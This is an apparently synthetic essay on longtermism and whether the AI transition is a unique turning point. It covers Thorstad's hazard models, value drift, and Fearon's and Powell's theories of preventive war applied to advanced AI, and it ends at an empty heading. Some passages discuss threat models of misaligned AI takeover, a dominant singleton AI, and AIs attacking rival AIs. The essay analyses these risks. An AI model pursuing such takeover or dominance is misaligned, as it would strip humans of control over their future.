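# Continuing conflict and value drift among many AI systems after the AI transition

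## The claim that the AI transition is a unique turning point, and the objection to it

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from below human ability to far above it and takes over most work, research and military power. Longtermists, who hold that most of what matters morally lies in the far future, often treat this as the decisive period in history. They think that handling it badly could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, and that once people have handled it well, the worst danger is over and civilisation can last for a very long time, perhaps spreading across the galaxy.

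The objection to this view is that powerful AI systems, the states that own them and large populations of digital minds (AIs or emulated human brains that run on computers and can be copied) could keep competing with one another after the transition. Wars could recur and values could keep changing, in which case the transition would be one dangerous period among many.

### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely in the next few centuries. A hinge here means a time when people can influence the long-run future far more than people at other times can. Parfit barely argued for the claim. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) set out to test it, beginning with two worldviews that might lead someone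 to believe it.

One is the time of perils, a phrase MacAskill took from the astronomer Carl Sagan. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of civilisation's potential, and the hazard is the chance of one in a given century. On the time of perils view, hazard is high now because nuclear weapons, and soon engineered pathogens, let humanity destroy itself before it has learned to manage such power. Proponents expect hazard to fall to a very low level within a few centuries, because people will have grown wiser or spread to other planets.

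MacAskill noted that this holds only if extinction risk eventually falls, and the objection to the view is based on that condition. If the risk stays high indefinitely, we should not expect a very long future, and the main reason for thinking it enormously valuable to reduce the risk today disappears.

The other worldview is value lock-in, which MacAskill associated mainly with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI. On this view, the turning point is the invention of a technology that lets the people alive at the time keep their values in force forever. In this scenario, an AI improves its own intelligence, which makes it better at improving itself, and perhaps within weeks it surpasses all of humanity combined. Its goals, or those of the people who control it, then determine what happens to every resource within reach. This would be a turning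 point because it fixes the future's course, whether or not that future is good or even safe.

### MacAskill's doubts and what became of them

MacAskill wanted a definition that would help an altruist decide whether to spend money now or invest it for later. Investing could make far more money available, since a 5% real annual return multiplies it about 17,000-fold in two centuries. He therefore defined how influential a time is by how much expected good a person can do then with a unit of resources, counting only direct spending and not investment. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a 2019 forum post that was an earlier version of the paper, defined one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources, for direct work, to a longtermist living in the first time than to one living in the second.

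MacAskill's first argument against the hinge claim concerns base rates. Suppose you reason as if you were a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If humanity settles a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people may be still to come, and the chance that you are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the prior is one in a hundred million, and raising it to one in ten takes evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance favours its hypothesis by a factor of about three. He thought it more likely that the reasoning behind the hinge claim had gone wrong somewhere, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that it wasn't shuffled.

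The second argument is an induction from the past. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most existential risks, could do nothing about them, and held moral beliefs that we now find appalling. We would want that person to pass their money on to us. Since knowledge keeps growing, we should probably pass ours on too. MacAskill granted that the present is unusual in ways that could make it influential, because everyone still lives on one planet and growth is too fast to last. After 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would reach 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. But he took these facts to show that the next few thousand years are special, a much weaker claim than that our own lifetimes are.

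Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill was assessing a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that a vast number of people will live, whereas Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt. Uncertainty about survival changes the base-rate calculation. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. The prior that you are among the million most influential of them is the average of 1/N over possible futures. This can be far larger than 1 divided by the average N, because short futures contribute most to the average of 1/N. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive are the last, the prior is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000. That is roughly thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

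Mogensen also questioned MacAskill's use of the word "influential". MacAskill counted time spent recruiting more impartial altruists as investment but seemed to count shaping the values of one's age as direct spending, and it is hard to see why he drew the line there. The natural definition of investing, using resources for a distant payoff, would make everything a longtermist does investment and so settle the question by definition. The induction also fails to show that we should save if the good one can do by spending and the good one can do by investing have risen equally fast over the centuries. This seems right to me about the advice to save, but it does not undermine the simpler observation that later people will probably know more than we do.

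More definitions of the hinge of history have since appeared. In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) surveyed six from philosophical, futurist and activist writing and added a decision-theoretic one. They assessed whether each definition puts human agency at the centre, bears on decisions, and has implications for the use of resources. None fully met all three criteria. They concluded that people can justify strong action against present risks without showing that the present is unique, so many reasons to act would remain even if the hinge claim were completely refuted.

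MacAskill has shifted his position. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, headed part of its 2025 interview with him "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". He said he had been informally comparing the "outside view", which starts from how unlikely it is that we live at a crucial moment, with the "inside view", which starts from the mechanisms at work. He found that the inside view had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and progress in AI. He added that investment in AI was rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, and that AI might compress a century of technological development into a decade. These are good reasons to expect the transition to be soon and fast, but they don't bear on whether the centuries after it will be safe or settled, which is where the objection applies.

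### Risks that pass and risks that stay

A transition risk, or step risk, comes from a change itself, and civilisation faces it once. A state risk lasts as long as some condition lasts, and the total risk grows over time. The entry on *State vs. step risk* at the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, traces the distinction to Bostrom and gives asteroids as the example of a state risk. If nobody tries to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029. The entry's clearest example of a step risk is perhaps AI.

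*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares developing superintelligence to surgery for heart disease. The untreated patient faces a small daily risk that adds up to death within months. Surgery concentrates the danger into one operation, and a patient who survives it can expect many more years. Bostrom was writing about the life expectancy of people now alive, but longtermists often picture the fate of civilisation in the same way. According to the objection, civilisation would face a new, continuing danger after the transition, like a patient whose surgery leaves them with a chronic disease.

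The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates support the claim that the AI transition is a unique turning point. He put existential risk this century at about one in six, with almost two thirds of that coming from misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability whose goals conflict with ours. If that is a transition risk, surviving it removes most of the present hazard. War looks like a state risk, since it remains possible for as long as rival powers exist, and Ord said in an interview with Andy Fitch that perhaps a tenth of the century's risk would disappear if we could rule out war between great powers. Both figures are one philosopher's judgement, but anyone who presses the objection still has to explain why war after the transition would be much more dangerous than war now.

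### One power or many

Whether the AI transition is a unique turning point depends largely on how many powers remain after it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government or one dominant AI. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its world. In a multipolar world, several independent actors hold power and none can overrule the rest.

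The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein modelled whether to expect one dominant AI or many. In their model, a first AI prepares an attack on a second, which starts later and prepares a defence. The first ends up alone if preparing the attack takes less time than the second AI's lag plus the time it needs to prepare its defence. If the second AI starts two months behind and needs one month to defend itself, it survives only if the attack takes more than three months to prepare. The model therefore tends to produce a single winner. It covers only one round and leaves out bargaining, so a multipolar result means only that both AIs survived the first attempt. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein thought many AIs would on balance be safer for humans than one, because at least some would probably share human values, but they made an exception for persistent war, in which humans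 could die as bystanders.

Many powerful systems might remain, for several reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argued that even the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, may fail to dominate the others. AI may improve in small steps, so the leading system could crush one far behind it but not one just behind it. Competitors can copy a leader's methods, train on its models' answers or steal the models, and in 2025 AI companies were far from able to keep out a determined state. A rival that feared subjugation could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum left open one route to a large lead, in which AI systems keep finding better algorithms for building their successors faster than anyone else can follow.

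### The objection, step by step

1. The AI transition is a unique hinge only if hazard falls sharply afterwards and stays low, or if the transition fixes the course of the future.
2. Many rival actors may remain after the transition, with none able to overrule the rest.
3. Rivals in such a world may fight repeated wars, and competition among them may cause value drift, a change in the values that guide powerful actors in a direction that earlier actors would not endorse.
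4. Repeated war would keep hazard high, and drift would wear away the influence of choices made during the transition.
5. Later generations would then have about as much leverage over the long-run future as the generation that lives through the transition.
6. So the transition would not be a unique hinge.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave some support to the third and fourth steps. They listed five catastrophic risks from AI, including takeover by misaligned systems, misuse and preventive war, and stressed that these are "not one-shot". The first AGI might be safe enough while a more powerful successor is not. Governments might prevent misuse for years and then fail once the technology, the institutions or the people in charge had changed. This establishes that danger can return long after AGI exists, but not how often it would. They also defined "catastrophic" as at least 100 million deaths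 or something comparably bad, which civilisation might well survive.

The fifth step is the weakest. High hazard gives a generation leverage only if it can do something about the hazard, as MacAskill pointed out about our own generation. If later wars move too fast for anyone to prevent, people during the transition may have had the last chance to act, which would make the transition a turning point after all. The objection also differs from MacAskill's base-rate argument, which depends on there being an astronomical number of future people. Lasting high hazard makes so many people unlikely.

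War and drift weaken the hinge claim in different ways. War can end or cripple civilisation, so it affects both hazard and how long the future is likely to be. Drift can leave everyone alive but lower the value of the future or erase what earlier people chose, and it counts as an existential catastrophe only if the loss is drastic and permanent. Preventing one need not prevent the other, because rivals at peace can still drift, and rivals with stable values can still go to war over them. Defenders of the hinge claim can reply that a singleton will form, that rivals will bind themselves to agreements they cannot break, that holding territory will become much easier than taking it (defence dominance), or that values will settle and stay stable.

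## Thorstad's model of how later risk changes the value of surviving the transition

The objection depends on how much hazard would remain after the AI transition, and a simple model makes that dependence exact. The philosopher David Thorstad extended a model of Toby Ord's in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and later revised the argument in *High risk, low reward*. He was challenging the claim that the best ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. Many people who make this claim also think the hazard is very high now, and they suppose that a high hazard supports the claim. Thorstad argued that it undermines the claim unless the hazard will soon fall a long way. He accepted his opponents' ethics for the sake of argument, including the view that we should maximise expected value, so the dispute is about facts.

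### When the hazard never changes

Thorstad began with what he called the Simple Model. Every century of civilisation has the same value, v, and carries the same hazard, r. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. A century counts only if civilisation gets through it, so the present century contributes v(1 − r) in expectation, the next contributes v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on for ever. The sum of this series is the value of the world:

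V[W] = v(1 − r)/r

At r = 20%, Thorstad's figure for a pessimist, the whole future is worth four times as much as one century, and at r = 0.1% it is worth 999 times as much.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's hazard by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and changes nothing in later centuries. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Those who get through have this century and everything they can expect after it, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r, or simply v/r. The cut is therefore worth

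V[X] = fr × v/r = fv

and r has dropped out. A high hazard gives the cut a better chance of being what saves civilisation, but it also means that civilisation will probably not last long afterwards, and the two effects cancel. Halving a hazard of 20% is worth exactly as much as halving one of 2%. Even removing all of this century's hazard gains no more than v.

Thorstad tried several ways of defending the pessimist's case. One was to measure cuts in percentage points, since going from 20% to 10% may be harder than going from 2% to 1%. This weakens the case further, because cutting the hazard by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v if r is 20% and 0.5v if r is 0.2%. Another was to let later centuries be more valuable than this one. At r = 20%, a 10% relative cut is worth 0.5v if value grows in proportion to time, 4.5v if it grows with the square of time, and 60.5v if it grows with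 the cube, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in every direction. But growth helps far more when the hazard is low. With quadratic growth and r = 0.2%, the same 10% cut is worth 49,950v. Supposing that we can reduce the hazard in every future century at once doesn't help the pessimist much either. A 10% cut in all of them, starting from 20%, is worth five-ninths of a century.

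### When the hazard falls

The rescue that works is the time of perils. Let the hazard be r for N centuries, counting this one, and then drop to a post-transition hazard r<sub>l</sub> for good. A civilisation that reaches the safer period can expect a future worth V<sub>SAFE</sub> = v(1 − r<sub>l</sub>)/r<sub>l</sub>, by the same sum as before. Cutting this century's hazard by a fraction f is now worth

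V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + r(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> f V<sub>SAFE</sub>

The first term is the value gained within the perilous centuries, and it can never exceed v. The second multiplies the chance that the cut saves civilisation this century, fr, by the chance of getting through the other N − 1 perilous centuries and by the value of what lies beyond them. Only the second term can be large. Thorstad worked out the total for a 10% cut when r is 20%:

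| Post-transition hazard | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(Thorstad's prose attaches the 160v to a later hazard of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16v there.)

The value is high only if the perils are short and the later hazard is very low. Thorstad illustrated the first condition by comparing a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, with a long life to follow, with one who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and should enjoy the time instead. People who expect the AI transition within decades, and expect it to end the perils, can accept the first condition because for them N is about one, so their case depends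 on whether r<sub>l</sub> is very low.

### Leverage now and leverage later

With N = 1, the formula simplifies to fv × r/r<sub>l</sub>. If r = 20%, a 10% cut by the generation that lives through the transition is worth 0.1v if the hazard stays at 20% afterward, as in the Simple Model. The cut is worth 2v if the hazard falls to 1%, and 200v if it falls to 0.01%. The next generation faces a constant hazard, so the Simple Model applies to it, and a 10% cut in the hazard of its own century is worth 0.1v whatever r<sub>l</sub> is.

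| Post-transition hazard | 10% cut during the transition | 10% cut a century later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.1v | 1:1 |
| 1% | 2v | 0.1v | 20:1 |
| 0.01% | 200v | 0.1v | 2,000:1 |

The ratio, which equals r/r<sub>l</sub>, measures how uniquely important the transition is. At 1:1, the transition is one dangerous century among many. At 2,000:1, nothing later people can do to reduce the risk in their own century matters nearly as much as reducing the risk in the transition.

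The ratio would be 1:1 throughout if we compared equal cuts in percentage points, because preventing a given chance of extinction is worth as much next century as it is during the transition. But a generation that faces a hazard of 0.01% in its century would gain only v by removing all of it, whereas people in the transition would gain 2,000v by removing theirs. Comparing equal fractional cuts captures this difference, but assumes that a tenth of a small hazard is about as easy to remove as a tenth of a large one.

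The ratio also leaves out anything a generation can do about the hazard of later centuries, r<sub>l</sub>, which matters more than anything else in the model. To people in the transition, a permanent 10% cut in r<sub>l</sub> would be worth more than four times as much as a 10% cut in the transition's own hazard. If the transition is the only time when anyone can set r<sub>l</sub>, for instance because the winners then set the rules permanently, it is a hinge even if the hazard stays fairly high. If later generations can lower r<sub>l</sub> too, the table leaves out some of their influence, and the transition is less special than 20:1 or 2,000:1 suggests.

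### Adding drift

Thorstad's models don't include drift, but it can be added with one more term. Suppose that values move steadily away from those of the people now choosing, so that each century is worth a fraction d less to them than the one before. The factor (1 − r) in the series for the value of the future then becomes (1 − r)(1 − d), which for small r and d is nearly the same as a hazard of r + d. With a hazard of 1%, the future is worth 99v without drift and about 33v if d is 2%, roughly the same as with a 3% hazard and no drift.

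Steady drift therefore makes surviving the transition less valuable. At a later hazard of 1%, the value of the 10% cut falls from 2v to about 0.7v. The ratio changes little, because drift shrinks the value of a later generation's cut in about the same proportion. Drift counts against uniqueness in another way, because as long as it can still be stopped, no single century is the time to stop it. Stopping a 2% drift today would raise the value of the future from 33v to 99v, and stopping it a century from now would still secure 98% of that gain for the civilisation then alive.

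Drift that can go in either direction has a different effect. If a society is in either a better or a worse state and has a 10% chance of switching each century, a choice that puts it in the better state today makes 80% as much difference next century, 64% as much the century after, and about 11% as much after ten centuries. The average quality of the future need not fall, but the early choice gradually stops affecting it. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calls later events that undo or duplicate what an earlier choice achieved "exogenous nullifying events", and observes that they act like a discount rate on attempts to make a lasting difference. The objection is clearest in this case, because every generation has the same influence over the few centuries that follow it.

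But wandering erases early choices only if something keeps pulling values back towards a usual range. Tarsney noted that if values follow an unbiased random walk, equally likely to step up or down from wherever they are, then moving society one step up improves its expected position by one step at every later time. Competition might pull values back, if the same kinds of values keep winning whatever people chose at the start.

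### A hazard that keeps falling

If the risk of catastrophe per century stays constant, however small, catastrophe is certain eventually. If the risk falls fast enough, the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total. For example, if it starts at 10% and halves every century, the total is 20%, and civilisation has about an 81% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If it falls more slowly, from 10% in the first century to a half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is again certain eventually, although the chance of lasting a million centuries is about 24%.

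A falling hazard does more to raise the value of surviving the transition than to make the transition unique. When the hazard halves every century, each generation has roughly half the leverage of the one before it. People in the transition would have the most leverage, but many later generations would also have some.

The best-developed reason to expect falling hazard is economic. In Aschenbrenner (2020), *Existential risk and growth*, society divides its workers between producing consumption goods, which add to the hazard, and producing safety, which lowers it. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the best policy moves workers into safety, and the hazard rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad called this probably the best argument for the time of perils, but he objected that pessimists attribute the risk to technology, not consumption,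 and that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, started from technologies that may threaten civilisation, which partly answers the first objection, and found that faster growth typically lowers the total risk unless policy fails in extreme ways. The newest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), still relied on a planner whose willingness to pay for safety rises with wealth. That reliance is the weak point in a multipolar world. Thorstad noted that safety benefits every country, so each would rather leave the cost to the others, and a rich world of rivals might spend its wealth on weapons.

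### If nobody knows the later hazard

Nobody knows the true value of r<sub>l</sub>, but each calculation so far has used a single figure for it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the EA Forum, objected to this. It began with the *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. At that rate civilisation has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, but only if we are sure that the rate is fixed. Some of the risks people fear may not exist, because superintelligence may be impossible, and a benign singleton might remove the others. The critique proposed a credence of 5% or 10% that something will secure our long-term survival.

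We can put the higher of those figures into the model, with a 10% credence that the later hazard will be 0.01% and a 90% credence that it will stay at 20%. The 10% cut is worth 200v in the first case and 0.1v in the second, so its expected value is about 20v. Averaging the hazards first, to get 18%, and then using the formula would give 0.11v, which is too low by a factor of about 180. The safe futures are so much longer that they account for most of the expected value even when they are unlikely.

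When a reader asked why the critique used 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, its author answered that the figure was a subjective judgement. The choice matters less than one might think, because continuing danger removes the great value of surviving only if it is nearly certain. At 0.5% the cut is still worth about 1.1v, eleven times its value if danger were certain to continue, and at 50% it is worth about 100v. To bring it down to 0.2v, one would have to be about 99.95% sure that the hazard will stay at 20%.

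Nick Beckstead, whose 2013 dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* helped to found longtermism, thought such certainty unreasonable. In a sentence the critique quotes, he called it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. According to Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, the notes to a podcast episode, Beckstead assumed at least a 1% chance that civilisation would last that long and, if it did, at least a 1% chance that it would go on to 100 trillion years. These figures imply an expected future of at least 10 billion years. They also require a much lower risk than the bottom row of Thorstad's table, where a constant hazard of 0.01% per century gives an average future of only a million years and practically no chance of a billion. For a 1% chance of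 lasting a billion years, a constant hazard would have to be about one in two million per century.

Even a small credence in such safety may be unreasonable. A report by David Bernard, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, listed eighteen premises that might be needed for a strong version of the time of perils, in which well-behaved AI ends the danger. They cover the present hazard, AI's power to reduce it, the goodness of the future and the right moral theory. Several concern the problems that the objection stresses. An aligned AI, one that pursues the goals people intended, would have to stay aligned indefinitely and stop every misaligned rival. It would also have to deal with wars between great powers, which Bernard thought would probably be harder to prevent than natural disasters, and which AI might make worse by speeding up arms races. Bernard suggested that anyone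 who relied on this version alone would be acting on a probability below 1%.

If each of the eighteen premises had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 2%. But they are not independent, and Bernard called them placeholders that need not all be necessary. Several have nothing to do with hazard, such as the premises that farmed and wild animals will not suffer too much and that we should add up welfare across lives. A credence below 1% in the whole list is therefore compatible with a much higher credence in a low r<sub>l</sub>. The report also quoted Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, who thought it more than 50% likely that civilisation would reach a robustly safe state if it survived. In the example, a probability that high makes the cut worth 100v or more.

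### Why the same reply does less for uniqueness

The reply from uncertainty does not show that the transition is probably a unique hinge. It makes the cut in the hazard worth 20v during the transition and 0.1v afterwards, but that 200:1 ratio is an average. There is a 10% chance that the ratio is 2,000:1 and a 90% chance that it is 1:1, in which case people in the transition have no more leverage than their successors. Somebody deciding whether to reduce the hazard can still reasonably act on the average, because a small chance of an enormous benefit may justify the effort.

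The example assumed that if the transition fails to bring safety, nothing later will. Suppose instead that in every perilous century there is a 10% chance that the hazard will fall to 0.01% for good once the century is over, and that otherwise it stays at 20%. A 10% cut in the present century's hazard is then worth about 71v, far more than before, because a civilisation that survives has another chance of becoming safe. But the same cut is worth exactly as much in any later century that is still perilous, so the present century is not special.

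This result shows how later generations could have about as much leverage as ours, as the fifth step of the objection claims, even if a long and safe future is quite possible. For the claim to hold, the hazard must stay high for some time after the transition, and it must still be possible to end it. The claim fails if the transition either produces lasting safety or rules it out for good.

Surviving several more centuries would also be evidence that the risk is low. If the only possibilities are a lasting risk of 20% per century and a lasting risk of 0.01% per century, with credences of 90% and 10%, then survivors should have raised their credence in the lower risk to about 25% after five centuries and about 91% after twenty. We can't use that evidence now, so it does not make the transition any less dangerous, but later generations would be better placed than we are to judge which of them,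 if any, live at a hinge.

### The argument that Thorstad set aside

Besides the argument from wealth, Thorstad examined two reasons to expect the hazard to fall steeply. One was the spread of people to other planets, which he thought would come too slowly to help much against man-made dangers. The other was growing wisdom, which Sagan and Ord hoped would make humanity safer. Ord pictured humanity as an adolescent who will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objected that neither Sagan nor Ord had explained how these virtues would arise or lower the hazard. He then tested the idea of unity with a rough calculation. If a country with 5% of the world's people merged with all the others into a single actor, it would serve the interests of twenty times as many people. Reducing existential risk would then be at most twenty times more important to it, which is far short of what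 the pessimist needs.

This calculation leaves out the end of rivalry, which matters most when rivalry is the source of the danger. A country that became part of a single world power would care about more people, but it would also have nobody left to fight, so a hazard that comes from war could fall by much more than a factor of twenty. Similarly, if values drift because rivals must keep up with one another, ending the rivalry could stop the drift.

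In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mentioned that AI might end the time of perils, for example by bringing civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He declined to discuss this possibility because the reply depends on conceptual and empirical questions about AI that are difficult to address in one paper. His doubts about wisdom, wealth and space therefore don't address the main reason for expecting a unique transition. They also don't prove the objection, because r<sub>l</sub> is an input to his model, and its size depends on whether rival powers would go on fighting and whether anything could keep their values from changing.

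## Why war could recur between two states whose power keeps shifting

The level of hazard after the AI transition depends partly on how often rival powers go to war, and therefore on why they go to war at all. Conflicting aims and the lack of a world government are not enough to explain war, because war destroys lives and wealth. Two states would both do better to agree in advance on roughly the division they expect a war to produce, and to share what it would have destroyed.

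### Why rational states fight

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and the war costs each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to either side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40 to war. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that anyone who wants to explain a war between rational states must say what kept them from reaching such a settlement.

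More generally, if the first state wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize, both would rather accept any settlement that gives the first state a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> than fight. This bargaining range is as wide as the combined costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The range exists however unequal the states are. If the first state has a 90% chance of winning and war costs each side 10% of the prize, the range runs from 80% to 100%, and the weaker state does better to give up most of the prize than to fight.

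Settlements can still fail because the two sides disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 55 from war, so together they demand 110 out of a total of 100. In this example, war becomes possible once the two estimates add up to more than 120%. But rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so one side must know something the other doesn't and have a reason to keep it secret or lie about it. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders thought Japan too weak to dare attack. The Japanese knew they were stronger than that, but the Russians would not have believed them if they had simply said so, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

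A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer some deal to war but at least one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shootout, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it.

He also considered stakes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing, since states can pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. Another political scientist, Robert Powell, argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that disputes over indivisible stakes are also commitment problems. Two states that cannot divide a territory could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser might refuse to hand the territory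 over.

### When power is about to shift

Powell's account of commitment problems applies most directly when the balance of power is shifting. Suppose two states share 100 every year, and a war would permanently destroy 20% of it. Each now has an even chance of winning a war, but both know that one of them is growing stronger. The declining state can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 a year if it fights now. If it waits until its rival has an 80% chance of winning, the rival could get 0.8 × 80 = 64 a year by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves the declining state with at most 36. It therefore does better to fight now. If the rival's chance will rise only to 65%, the rival can insist on 52, and the declining state prefers peace because it can keep up to 48.

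Write Δ for the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d for the share that war destroys. If both states care enough about the future, war follows when

Δ(1 − d) > d

so the rise must be somewhat larger than the combined cost of the war. When d is 20%, the threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points. A deal that gave the declining state 45 a year for good would suit both sides better than war, but once the rising state was strong it would ask for more, and nothing could hold it to its promise. As Fearon pointed out, the declining state need not fear a future attack. It fears the peace that it will have to accept.

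The speed of the rise matters as much as its size. While the rising state is still weak, it can offer its rival the entire 100 a year to avoid war. If the declining state accepts, it gets 100 a year during the rise but only 36 a year afterwards, instead of the 40 a year it could have had by fighting. On these numbers, it prefers war only if it looks ahead more than sixteen times as long as the rise takes. That means looking ahead more than 800 years if the rise takes fifty years, and more than sixteen years if it takes one.

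Powell showed that two other commitment problems work in the same way. The first arises when striking first brings an advantage, because a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike, which shifts power to the rival. In the example, no settlement holds if a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks than when its rival does. The second arises when the stakes are themselves a source of power, such as high ground on a border. States may fight over these if a single concession would move the odds by more than 25 points.

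The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon was more cautious, even about 1914. German leaders did fear the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. But at the start of the crisis the Germans seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but was probably not enough to cause it.

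Preparing for war also costs money, and Powell suggested that this cost alone could lead to fighting. If each state has half of the 100 but must spend 15 a year on arms to deter the other, it keeps 35, which is less than the 40 it can expect from a war whose winner can stop arming. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

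In Powell's model of preventive war, war can happen at most once, because power shifts only once and the winner takes everything for good, becoming a singleton with no rival. War recurs only if power keeps shifting and wars end, as most real ones have, with the loser surviving or new rivals taking its place.

### What advanced AI changes

Military power has mostly followed population and industry, which take decades to change. AI could make it shift much faster. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the competitive balance was already changing over weeks and months instead of years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warned that AI systems which build better successors could quickly give one state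 a decisive advantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* first considers the premise that, if the United States alone built superintelligence, China would expect its government to fall or its great-power status to end. On that premise, in Powell's terms, China would expect the United States to become nearly certain of victory.

Even so, Rendall and colleagues saw reasons to doubt that a preventive war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. They thought leaders might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, especially if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

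AI also makes strength harder to measure. States can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues noted that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Brundage observed that outsiders can roughly estimate how much computing power a country has, but find it difficult to verify what the country uses it for. Two rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning could easily add up to well over 100%. But Rendall and colleagues also thought that AI might provide better information, help monitor arms agreements and even let states make binding commitments, which would remove the commitment problem.

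Fighting without soldiers would reduce what a government loses by going to war, at least if it has to answer for casualties. Smaller losses narrow the bargaining range and lower every threshold in the model. If war destroyed 4% of the prize instead of 20%, a rise of just over four points in a rival's chance of winning would be enough for a preventive war. Two optimistic states' estimates of their own chances would only have to add up to a little over 104% to be enough for war. The ability to rebuild an economy within a few years using AI would have a similar effect, because temporary damage matters little to a state planning for the next few centuries. In Fearon's version of the preventive war model, where war causes a single fixed loss, a sufficiently patient state will fight to prevent almost any lasting rise in its rival's power.

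Nuclear weapons strongly discourage preventive war. In Powell's model, if a war would destroy a third of everything, starting one would not be worthwhile even if the rival's chance of winning would otherwise rise from 50% to 100%. If it would destroy half, two states would have nothing to gain by fighting even if each were certain of winning. How much AI changes this therefore depends on whether it can take away a country's ability to strike back. Some of the analysts that Rendall and colleagues surveyed worry that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence impenetrable.

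Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, Fearon argued in a chapter for Perry World House that invading a country that can still hit back at a few of the invader's cities would remain dangerous, however many AI-directed drones the invader had. The weaker state has many ways to respond, including smuggling warheads into the attacker's cities in advance. If he is right, AI may help a state win battles without making it much less dangerous to conquer a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues replied that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make leaders quick to strike in a crisis.

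### Whether wealth would remove the motive

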